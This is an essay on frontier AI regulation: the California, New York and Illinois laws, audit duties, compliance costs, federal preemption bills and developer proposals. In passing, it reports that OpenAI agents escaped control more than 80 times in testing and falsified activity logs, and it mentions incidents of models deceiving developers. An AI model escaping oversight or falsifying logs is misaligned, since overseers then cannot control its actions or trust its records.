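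On its title page, the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. Yet its allegations that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards closely resemble breaches of SB 53. The older laws may offer broader remedies. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to remove the danger, whereas the legislature's summary of SB 53 mentions only a civil penalty.

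According to the complaint, OpenAI also admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If so, the state learned the scale of the problem through an investigation that began after OpenAI's own public disclosure, rather than through SB 53's incident reports. Bonta complains that OpenAI is still withholding details of the full set of incidents. A broader reporting duty would have given the state this kind of information routinely.

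It is hard to judge whether California has enough specialists to use such information. Bonta has described his office as "beefing up" its AI expertise, according to the blog The Criterion AI. The emergency office has hired at least one researcher, Michael Chen, who helped write the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), the most detailed study of how to implement the law. The study appeared in November. Its lead writer, Scott Singer, also helped write the California Report.

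*Trust but Verify* defends SB 53 as a response to the evidence dilemma, because disclosure can produce the evidence that later laws need. It leaves California to decide, among other things, which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. It also concludes that the state must develop its capacity to evaluate models and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. These criticisms are more telling because they come from people sympathetic to the law, some of whom have ties to the industry it regulates. Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on the study, has joined OpenAI.

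Newsom's office answered criticism over the break-in by saying that SB 53 "was designed to be updated". But the update process covers only the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The legislature itself would have to change the definition of a critical safety incident.

Legislators have begun to reconsider what they left out of SB 53. On December 7, 2026, Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who supports the bill, argued in *RTFB* (2026) that it would bring SB 53 "closer to what it should have been". A day later, PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reported that lawmakers wanted to place independent safety auditors inside companies building the most advanced models. That would go further than the audits they had removed from SB 53 fifteen months earlier.

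## New York and Illinois on outside audits

New York dropped an independent audit requirement from its frontier AI bill three months before California did. Alex Bores, a Democratic state assemblyman, had included a yearly audit when he introduced the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in March 2025. Legislators removed the audit before they passed the bill in June, and Governor Kathy Hochul later replaced much of the remaining text with wording from California's SB 53. In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315.

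### What Bores first proposed

Bores wrote in a memo that he wanted AI laboratories to have a safety plan, let a third party review it, disclose major security incidents, and not fire employees who flag risks, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

His first draft, the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), closely resembled SB 1047. Like that bill, it required developers to publish a safety framework, keep test records detailed enough for the tests to be repeated, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. It also barred them from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage. The draft covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computation to train frontier models.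 It also counted some smaller models as frontier models if a developer had made them by distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one.

The auditor would have checked compliance with all of these duties, including the ban on deploying a dangerous model. To check compliance with the ban, the auditor would have had to judge whether a model's risk was unreasonable, which existing tests often cannot determine. The auditor would have seen unredacted documents, assessed the company's internal controls and listed any breaches. The company would then have published a redacted report and shown the Attorney General the full one on request.

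The draft required only that audits be "consistent with best practices" and gave little detail on how to conduct them. The duty would have begun when the act took effect, so developers would have had 90 days from the act becoming law to find someone qualified to do work that hardly anyone had done before.

### When the audit disappeared

Published accounts disagree about whether the bill still required an audit when the legislature passed it. eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* lists third-party audits among the duties in the approved bill. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) reports that recent amendments had removed them.

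The bill texts show that MultiState is right. Open States, which tracks legislation, lists two revised printings of the Assembly bill, dated May 16 and June 9. The June 9 printing, the New York State Assembly's amended *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), contains neither the audit duty nor the section protecting whistleblowers, and it is the version named in the later amendments as the one they replace. The audit duty was therefore removed no later than June 9, three days before the legislature passed the bill, and not by Hochul's changes in December.

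It is less clear whether legislators removed the audit requirement in May or in June. Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was introduced* lists the print number of the May version and describes yearly audits, but it dates that text to March 5, so it may describe the first draft.

MultiState attributes the removal of the audit requirement to concerns about its cost and effectiveness. As for the whistleblower section, Bores's office believed New York's labour law already covered most or all of the same conduct. Within days of the vote, the California Report recommended the kind of independent assessment that New York had just dropped.

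The June text also made it harder to hold a developer responsible for what other people did with its model. The March text required only that the developer's activities made the harm "substantially easier or more likely". The June text also required that those activities were a substantial factor in the harm, that the other person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable, and that different safeguards could have prevented or reduced the harm.

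Fines changed from a share of computing costs to fixed caps. The first draft allowed up to 5% of what a developer had spent on computing to train its frontier models, and up to 15% for later violations. The June version capped them at $10 million and $30 million. This favoured the largest companies, because it lowered the maximum for developers that had spent more than $200 million and raised it for those that had spent less.

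The bill that the legislature passed kept the ban on deploying a dangerous model. The Attorney General could still seek a fine or a court order for any violation, even if no harm had occurred. The bill was therefore closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53 in its most important duty, although it no longer required outside audits. It passed by 119 votes to 22 in the Assembly and 58 to 1 in the Senate, according to the party totals in Mowshowitz's *RTFB the RAISE Act* (2025).

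### The campaign against the bill and its sponsor

Opponents began campaigning against the bill before the vote. Mowshowitz, who supported it, wrote that a16z had circulated a memo opposing it and had reportedly called legislators. He also quoted Brianna January of Chamber of Progress, who called the bill "an eviction notice for New York's 9,000 AI startups".

Her claim was badly exaggerated. The duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on training computation, and MultiState expected them to reach a handful of companies, such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. As with SB 1047, nearly all start-ups faced only an indirect risk.

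By December, AI companies and start-ups were urging major changes that would bring the bill closer to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet had opposed SB 53 in California only a few months earlier. Once SB 53 was law, companies had less trouble with a second state adopting the same rules than with one adopting stricter rules.

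Bores was by then running for Congress in New York's 12th district and pressing Hochul to sign his bill. In the second week of December, a political action committee called Leading the Future began running advertisements against him there, claiming that the RAISE Act would "fail to keep people safe" and "crush jobs". The bill's text gives little support to the claim about jobs, since it imposed no duties on the great majority of employers.

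The advertisements probably did not shape the law, because Governor Hochul was already replacing the text that Leading the Future attacked. She sent legislators her rewrite in the same week. The industry's earlier lobbying is a more likely influence. Bloomberg Government's *NY's Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025) reported that her version removed key provisions that technology companies opposed.

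### What Hochul changed

A New York governor can sign a bill on the understanding that legislators will then pass a second bill to amend it. These changes are called chapter amendments, and MultiState calculated in 2025 that Hochul had used them on about one bill in seven. Axios reported that she replaced the original text of the RAISE Act with wording nearly identical to SB 53. She reportedly threatened to veto the bill otherwise, and Bores negotiated to keep several of his provisions.

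Hochul signed the original bill on December 19, 2025. Legislators introduced amendments in January and finished passing them on March 11, and she signed them on March 27, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The resulting law, the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, completely replaces the June text.

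| | First draft, March 2025 | Passed, June 2025 | Final, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the fullest duties | Developers that spent over $100 million on training computation | Same | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Outside audit | Every year | None | None |
| Ban on deploying a model that creates unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | None |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | None | None |
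| What developers must report | Events showing a greater risk of critical harm | Same, plus critical harm itself | The four kinds of incident in SB 53 |
| Normal deadline for reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 5% of computing cost, then 15% | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Court orders against violations | Yes | Yes | None |
| Registration and fee | None | None | Yes |

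The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* calls the loss of the deployment ban perhaps the most significant change. Without the ban, a developer whose own tests reveal a serious danger can still release the model if it publishes an honest summary of the results. The developer's framework might forbid such a release, and breaking the framework is still illegal, but the developer writes the framework and may revise it.

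Commentators have described the ban as both stricter and looser than it was. It applied only to unreasonable risks, so a developer could have defended a release by showing that its precautions were sensible. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* nonetheless lists it under "strict liability", which normally means liability without fault. MultiState wrote that the ban covered models that the developer itself judged too risky, but the text did not leave that judgment to the developer, and a court would have had the final say.

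In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) argued that the ban was pointless alongside an audit, because an audit is either thorough enough to detect unreasonable risks or it isn't. But an annual audit is mostly retrospective. A company might release several models between audits, and the ban would have applied to each of them on the day of release. His objection is stronger on cost, because a developer that had paid for a clean audit could still have been sued over the same model.

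The amendments kept the 72-hour deadline but limited what developers must report. The June version would have required developers to report a stolen model or a critical failure of their controls if the event demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. The final law copies SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, under which most kinds of event count only after someone has been hurt. New York will therefore receive reports sooner than California does, but only on the same narrow set of events. The escape of OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 would raise the same doubt in New York as it did in California.

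The act also lost its special requirements for distilled models, which Axios's sources linked to foreign developers such as DeepSeek. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of training a model on ChatGPT's output. The act still covers a foreign company that trains a model above 10^26 operations and offers it in New York, but it may not cover one that reaches similar capability with less compute by distilling another company's model.

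### What starts in New York on January 1, 2027

New York will require large frontier developers to produce a framework, model reports and quarterly summaries. The wording of these requirements comes almost verbatim from California's SB 53, so a company that already complies there has little new to write. New York adds a shorter deadline for incident reports, a register, a fee and a regulator with the power to make rules.

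All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having reasonable grounds to believe one has occurred. The contents of the report and the 24-hour rule for imminent danger are the same as in California. Mowshowitz argued that a similar duty in the June bill could be met in two sentences. Lawyers would probably spend longer deciding whether an event qualifies than writing the report.

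Under New York's new register, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's financial regulator. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, main owners and three contacts. A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it or did so in the past five years. The company renews the statement every two years, or sooner if something important changes. Failing to file can cost $1,000 a day.

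Filing is a condition of doing business, as a licence would be, but the office does not assess a model's safety before accepting a statement, and the act gives it no power to refuse permission for a particular release.

New York's fee may cost developers more than the paperwork. Large developers must cover the full cost of running the office in "pro rata shares", but the act sets neither an amount nor a formula for calculating those shares. California estimated that enforcing SB 53 would cost in the low millions of dollars a year. If New York's office cost $3 million a year and five companies split it equally, each would pay $600,000, or 0.12% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. With fifteen companies, each would pay $200,000.

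The office can also add requirements to report or publish information, such as what a developer learned from an incident, without another vote. It probably could not use this power to bring back the audit, since hiring an outsider to inspect a company goes well beyond reporting or publishing. But it could require much of the information that an auditor would want.

### Rinehart's estimate

The only estimate of the RAISE Act's compliance burden in hours came from Rinehart, who used the chatbot method he had tried on the federal reporting rule. In June 2025 he gave leading language models the bill and asked how long a frontier developer would need to comply. The results ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year and from 280 to 1,600 for each later year.

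At the lawyer's wage of $100.61 an hour, the first year would cost between about $108,000 and $283,000, and each later year between $28,000 and $161,000. Even the highest annual figure is less than 0.06% of revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million a year. The ten-year total, before discounting, would be between $361,000 and $1.7 million.

These figures are for a version of the bill that never became law. Rinehart published them on June 11, two days after the bill was reprinted without audits, but his article lists third-party audits, whistleblower protections and fines of 5% and 15%. All of these were in the first draft, and the May printing may have kept them. The final act should save developers some time because they no longer have to work with an auditor or record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. But it also adds quarterly summaries, public reports on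 new models and the disclosure statement, which should take more time. A developer that already does most of this work for California would need fewer extra hours than the requirements of either version imply.

Rinehart's estimates of hours also leave out much of what the first draft would have cost developers: the auditor's fee, sales lost if the deployment ban delayed a model, stronger safeguards, and lawsuits. For the final act, they omit a developer's share of the regulator's budget, which in the five-company example is more than twice the highest first-year estimate. A developer could therefore accept Rinehart's numbers and still have good reason to dislike the bill he assessed.

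Rinehart took the wide range of answers as a sign of how unpredictable the law would be, but the range may be due more to the method, which had also produced a wide range for the federal rule. Bores, whom Rinehart quotes, thought the bill would not require many changes from the vast majority of AI companies. If so, leading developers were already spending many of the hours in the estimate.

### What the Illinois audit covers

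Illinois moved much faster than New York. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed the first of four amendments to SB 315 on May 11, 2026. The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 ten days later, and the House passed it 110 to 0 on May 27. The law's definitions and thresholds closely follow those of California and New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) consider the yearly audit a significant step beyond both states' laws.

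The law takes effect in stages, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* sets out.

| Starting on January 1 of | Duties |
|---|---|
| 2027 | All frontier developers publish a report with each new model, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and protect safety employees who raise concerns. Large ones also register with the state every year, pay a share of its costs and send it regular summaries of internal risk assessments. |
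| 2028 | Large frontier developers publish and follow a framework, and hire an independent auditor every year. |
| 2029 | The state's emergency management agency begins publishing a yearly report on incidents. |

Delaying the framework requirement until 2028 makes little practical difference, because California already requires a framework from the same companies and New York soon will. The delay does give developers and potential auditors almost 18 months from the law's signing to prepare. A company that becomes a large frontier developer after that has 90 days before the audit duty applies.

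The auditor checks whether the developer has written a framework on the subjects the law lists, published it, put it into practice and complied with it. In the audit report, the auditor must state whether the developer substantially complied or materially deviated, assess the developer's internal controls and governance, and describe the auditor's methods and any conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign the report.

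Suppose a developer's framework commits it to testing every new model for the ability to help with biological weapons, and to restricting access if the model scores above a set limit. An auditor can request the dated results, compare them with the limit and find out who approved the release. This is the easier of the two jobs ARI distinguished. The law does not require the auditor to judge whether the test was good or the limit low enough, so a company could follow a weak framework faithfully and receive a clean report.

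The Illinois audit could give companies a reason to write vague frameworks, because a promise to apply "appropriate" safeguards is much harder to break than a promise to run a particular test. New York's law limits this somewhat by requiring a framework that describes the developer's practices "in detail". Large developers will probably write a single framework to cover every state, in which case New York's requirement would make the Illinois audit more useful.

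An auditor must have demonstrated competence in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. These rules prevent the most obvious corruption, but the company still chooses and pays its own auditor, a common weakness of private auditing. In a market with perhaps five clients, losing one would cost an auditor a large part of its possible income, so it can feel pressure to report favourably even without a bonus for doing so.

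Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the emergency agency. Publication gives outsiders some protection against a lenient auditor, because other specialists can judge the auditor's methods if the developer has not redacted the parts they need. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterwards.

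Illinois sets the same maximum fines as New York, $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The fines apply when a developer fails to publish required documents or breaches its own framework. An auditor's report of a material deviation could therefore give the Attorney General the evidence for a case. SB 53 provides no regular source of such evidence.

### Developers and trade groups on opposite sides

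OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315. Chamber of Progress, NetChoice, CCIA and TechNet opposed it.

This was a clear change for OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047 in 2024. Anthropic's position had changed less. It had worried about how much SB 1047's auditors would have to judge, and the Illinois audit mostly avoids that problem because it covers only the framework, whose contents the developer largely chooses.

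Both companies may also have expected to gain from the law. An audit would mainly test promises they had already made, and it would expose any competitor that had published a good framework and ignored it. A less careful developer would oppose the audit out of the same self-interest, so the two companies' support is weak evidence that the audit will be cheap for everyone.

The trade groups also represent many companies that aren't frontier developers and have nothing to gain from an audit of another company's framework. These members may fear that lawmakers will later extend the audit requirement to smaller companies or other kinds of AI. CCIA and TechNet had also opposed SB 53 even after California removed the audit requirement from it, so the audit was probably not their only reason for opposing SB 315. Their opposition had little visible effect in the House, which passed the bill without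 amendments and with no recorded votes against it.

### Whether anyone can do the audits

The most practical objection to mandatory audits is that frontier AI has no agreed auditing standards and too few qualified auditors. Financial auditors work from detailed accounting rules and need professional licences, but frontier AI has no equivalent, so two competent auditors could examine the same company and reach different conclusions.

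When California's legislators added an audit requirement to an earlier version of SB 53, they delayed its start until 2030. A California State Assembly committee analysis explained that the delay would give "the nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. Illinois allows two years less. Specialists are also scarce, and auditors will have to recruit from the same small group that developers and governments want to hire.

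Supporters can reply that the Illinois audit already has a standard, the developer's own framework. An auditor can check whether a company ran the test it promised even if the field disagrees about the best test for dangerous capabilities. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move away from relying solely on companies' own accounts of their compliance. Checking those accounts is a more modest aim than certifying a model as safe, and existing methods come much closer to achieving it.

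A few competent firms could also serve the whole market. BIS estimated in 2024 that at most fifteen companies were over its reporting thresholds, and some of them might not meet the Illinois revenue test. A legal requirement gives audit firms a reason to hire and train people. If states wait for an audit industry to appear before requiring audits, they could wait indefinitely.

On balance, the objection is convincing against the audit in the first RAISE draft, which could have begun within 90 days and required a judgement about unreasonable risk. It is much weaker against the Illinois audit. The remaining difficulty is technical, because an auditor who trusted activity logs like those that OpenAI's agents falsified could certify controls that had failed. The requirement of competence in frontier model safety matters because someone trained only to review documents would be unlikely to notice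 falsified logs.

### What an audit might cost

Critics of RAISE complained about the cost of audits, but no one in the debate gave a dollar figure that legislators could test. The hours method gives a rough range. At the $148 an hour that Rinehart used for outside cybersecurity consultants, a 2,000-hour audit, about one person's working year, would cost $296,000. An audit that took five people a year of full-time work would cost about $1.5 million, or 0.3% of revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold.

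People who can inspect a frontier developer's systems may charge far more than ordinary consultants. At $1,000 an hour, the five-person audit would cost $10 million, or 2% of revenue for a developer at the threshold. That would be a serious expense for the smallest company covered, but not for the largest. The audit is therefore the first duty in these state laws whose direct cost could plausibly reach millions of dollars a year for one developer, though it would still cost much less than a single $100 million training run.

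The developer's employees would also spend time answering questions and finding records. Rinehart's hours may include some of that work, since the draft he described contained an audit. A thorough auditor also needs to see confidential material, such as how the company protects its model weights. A leak from the auditor could cost more than the audit, so developers will have reason to choose firms with strong security. That may narrow an already small field and raise its prices.

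## Federal bills and the cost of differing state laws

From January 2027, a large frontier developer that offers its models nationwide will have to obey frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. Many investors, trade groups and members of the Trump administration want federal law to preempt, or displace, such state laws. Congress has considered several proposals since 2025 and enacted none. Some developers that once complained about state rules have begun asking for federal rules stricter than any state's.

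### The patchwork argument

If each of the fifty states writes its own rules, a developer must study all fifty sets and prove it follows them, so its costs grow with the number of states. It also can't train a separate model for each state, because one training run can cost $100 million or more. It has to build one model that satisfies every state, which in effect lets the strictest state decide what the whole country can use.

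The venture capital firm a16z argues that state laws on how companies build AI models risk violating the Commerce Clause, because much of their cost falls on people in other states. The clause gives Congress power over trade between the states, and courts have long read it as also limiting what states may do to that trade. A court can strike down even a state law that does not discriminate against other states if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. a16z would leave states free to punish harmful uses of AI within their borders.

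The legal scholar Kevin Frazier makes the argument on democratic grounds, saying that if legislators in Sacramento or Albany decide how companies train models, people in other states live with the result but cannot vote those legislators out. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute is more concerned about small companies, which cannot afford lawyers for every state. He points to the 1990s, when Congress adopted a light national policy for the internet, including a ban on new state taxes on internet access, before the states developed fifty of their own.

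The constitutional argument against state AI laws is weaker than it looks. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law against selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the affected farmers were in other states. California has an even stronger claim to regulate frontier AI, since several leading developers are headquartered there. Frazier's argument gives Congress good reason to act, but it does little to justify stopping states from acting when Congress does not, because a catastrophe could hurt Californians whatever voters elsewhere prefer.

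### How much the three frontier laws differ

The California, New York and Illinois laws use the same compute and revenue thresholds. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls their transparency requirements substantially identical. The main differences are that California allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, that New York and Illinois require registration and charge fees, and that only Illinois requires an outside audit.

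Despite these differences, a developer can comply with all three laws at once. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets California's deadline, and it can post one safety framework for all three states. The strictest state sets the standard, consistent with the patchwork argument, but only for documents and inspections. The three laws do not require a model to behave differently in Illinois than in California, so developers do not yet face the impossible task of training a separate model for each of the fifty states.

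Differences between state laws would have mattered more under SB 1047 or the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025. Both would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and courts in the two states could have disagreed about whether the same model did. The argument against a patchwork of state laws is therefore stronger the more precautionary those laws are, and weakest for the disclosure laws that states have enacted.

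The costs of even disclosure laws could add up if many more states passed them. A developer would spend about 16,700 hours a year on reports if all fifty states had such laws and each required as much separate work as the 2024 federal reporting rule would have required of each of fifteen companies. At a lawyer's wage of $100.61 an hour, that work would cost $1.7 million, or about 0.3% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold.

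Fees and audits would cost developers far more than lawyers' time. If every state opened an office that cost $3 million a year and divided the bill among five companies, each company would pay $30 million a year, or 6% of revenue for a company at the threshold. Fifty separate audits of 2,000 hours each, at $148 an hour, would add $14.8 million. States could avoid most of this cost by sharing a regulator and accepting one another's audits, but they don't have to. The cost of duplicate regulators and audits is therefore a better argument for a single federal law than the cost of lawyers' time, which opponents of state laws usually mention.

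The laws may also become less alike over time, because California's Department of Technology will recommend new definitions each year and New York's new office can add reporting requirements.

### What the bill counts include

Supporters of preemption often cite the number of AI bills in state legislatures, which Frazier and Thierer (2025) put at about 1,000. Most of these bills cover matters unrelated to building frontier models, such as chatbots for children, deepfakes, hiring software and the government's own use of AI, and most bills never become law. Only three state laws impose the frontier duties described here.

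The distinction matters because the other laws can reach far more companies. A small business that sells hiring software in thirty states may face thirty definitions of discrimination with only one lawyer. It could fairly complain about the patchwork of state laws, but a federal law that displaced only the three frontier laws would not help it. A law broad enough to help would also displace protections that have little to do with catastrophic risk.

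It is not always clear whether a state law regulates the use of AI or its development. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* gives the example of a state chatbot law. If the law covers only how companies offer a chatbot to the public, it regulates use. If it requires a company to change how it trains or tests the model before release, a court might decide that it regulates development.

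### Attempts at preemption

Since 2025, proposals for preemption have become narrower and have offered more federal regulation in exchange.

| Proposal | Effect on state law | Federal duties for developers | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Ten-year freeze on most laws restricting AI | None | The Senate removed it from a budget bill |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Lawsuits and pressure on funding | None | The state frontier laws still stand |
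| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Three-year freeze on laws that specifically regulate model development | Frameworks, incident reports and audits | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | National standards meant to avoid a patchwork | Frameworks, incident reports and audits | Referred to two House committees |
| Senate talks, September 2026 | Would override state AI laws | Duty of care, with power to block releases | No published text when the talks became public |

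The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing laws that restricted AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. Negotiators cut it from ten years to five, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had supported the moratorium. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had publicly opposed it because it offered no federal law to replace the state ones, according to the newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

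President Trump then tried to discourage state AI laws without Congress. In a December 2025 executive order, he directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept such laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and states kept passing AI laws. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act the same month, and Illinois enacted its law the following July.

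In March 2026 the White House set out what it wanted from Congress, calling AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that states should not regulate, Biometric Update reports in *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety, and their control over where companies build data centres. This is close to the division a16z and Frazier favour.

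#### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft on June 4, 2026, with four other members from both parties. It would freeze for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. In return, large frontier developers would have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, in most cases within 15 days, to a federal centre in the Commerce Department. The draft's definition of an incident is broader than California's in that it does not require anyone to have been hurt. But it leaves out models that deceive their developers, the one kind of incident that California's law covers before any harm occurs.

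The draft's audits would go much further than those in Illinois. Every six months, a licensed auditor would check whether the developer had complied and whether its precautions were adequate. Judging adequacy is harder than checking compliance, and Bullock thinks a federal agency could oversee it better than a state could. He expects auditors in Illinois, whom the companies choose and pay, to compete to cause their clients the least trouble. The federal centre could license auditors, withdraw their licences and set minimum standards.

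The Commerce Department could also set minimum quality standards for the frameworks, which California cannot do without changing its law. Bullock gives the example of Elon Musk's company xAI, which complies with California's law by publishing a framework that covers its practices only briefly and in general terms.

One national law of this kind might cost a developer more than the three state laws it replaced, so companies that support a federal law only to reduce paperwork might be disappointed with it. If each of the two yearly audits took as much work as five people do in a year, together they would cost about $3 million at an ordinary consultant's rate and $20 million at $1,000 an hour. The higher figure is 4% of revenue for a company just large enough to be covered. Violations could cost $1 million a day.

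Bullock identifies two important gaps in the draft. It is unclear about what happens if an auditor finds a developer's precautions inadequate, so the developer might be able to ignore the finding. It also protects employees who report violations of federal law but not those who report serious dangers that are legal. Trahan's office has signalled that it may be willing to fix both gaps.

Preemption drew the strongest objections. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group ARI, called it a "generational mistake" in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), because it would turn the current minimum for state laws into a federal maximum. A document from Trahan's office confirmed that the freeze would cover more than the three frontier laws. It would also displace a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, and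 part of another on marking AI-generated content.

Bullock calls the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but he would reject it as written because nobody can predict how many other laws the phrase "specifically regulating" would cover. He would accept federal audit, disclosure and incident-reporting requirements that replaced only the equivalent state duties. That seems a sensible test for any preemption proposal, because such a replacement would remove the duplication that raises costs while leaving other state laws alone.

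#### The FRONTIER Act and the Senate talks

On July 23 Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. They drew it from the larger draft, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. A senior Commerce Department official would write the detailed rules, license the auditors and evaluate incident reports. State attorneys general could ask to receive the incident reports. All frontier developers would have some duties, but only the largest would need a licensed auditor. The department could adjust the thresholds as the technology changes, according to Restrepo (2026) in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*.

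Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsors want uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state laws. The bill went to two House committees. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January.

In September, John Thune, the Republican Senate majority leader, was negotiating a stricter bill with Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. It would make developers design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarising a Reuters report). The bill would override state AI laws and put a precautionary federal law in their place.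 Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but any bill will still need President Trump's signature.

### How some developers came to ask for stricter rules

In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, and Anthropic objected to letting California fine a developer before any harm had happened. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), by June 2026 Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wanted the federal government to test models for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and to be able to block dangerous ones. His accompanying essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared the slowness of political institutions to that of a tree-creature in *The Lord of the Rings* that needs a whole day to say hello.

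Amodei called in September for slower AI development. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed the idea within nine hours. Politicians in Washington showed less urgency (PBS News, *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*, 2026).

#### Anthropic's draft bill

A month later, on October 16, Politico published a milder, confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent and involved more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. The bill would also displace state laws on disclosure, outside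 evaluation and incident reporting.

Safety advocates compared the draft unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act. Shakeel Hashim, writing for Transformer, objected that evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves, and that the government would find it much harder to block a model. Bullock expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Anthropic replied that the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

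Requiring the government to go to court has some merit. In June the Commerce Department had used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. Bullock writes that in practice this forced the company to withdraw the model from the public, with no due process. A court hearing would have given Anthropic a chance to answer. But it is hard to show that an unreleased model poses an imminent danger, since the danger may depend on who later obtains it. The draft would have protected developers from arbitrary orders, but it would also have made justified orders too slow.

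#### Amodei's November proposals

On November 30 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an outline for legislation that was stricter than the leaked bill on nearly every disputed point. Under the outline, government agencies or outside bodies they license would test frontier models. The government could block a release or an internal training run through a defined administrative process. Outside evaluators would work inside the laboratories with access like an employee's, much as bank examiners work inside banks. Developers would have to assess a model's risks when they began training it or using it internally, and wait before using a new model to help build the next one.

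Amodei also reversed the leaked bill's emphasis on preemption. He now wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum, and that states should be able to adopt stricter rules on most subjects (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). If Congress agreed, developers could face a strict federal law and a patchwork of stricter state laws, which a company mainly concerned with reducing its compliance burden would be unlikely to request.

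OpenAI's leaders published their own essay the same day. They proposed shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, with developers raising those limits only as they showed that their safeguards worked. They also disclosed that OpenAI had paused training its most capable models in September. Parekh notes that they named no enforcement mechanism or role for government, so OpenAI's proposal would add no legal duties as it stands. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's plan met with "a chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

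### What a wait of 60 to 90 days would cost

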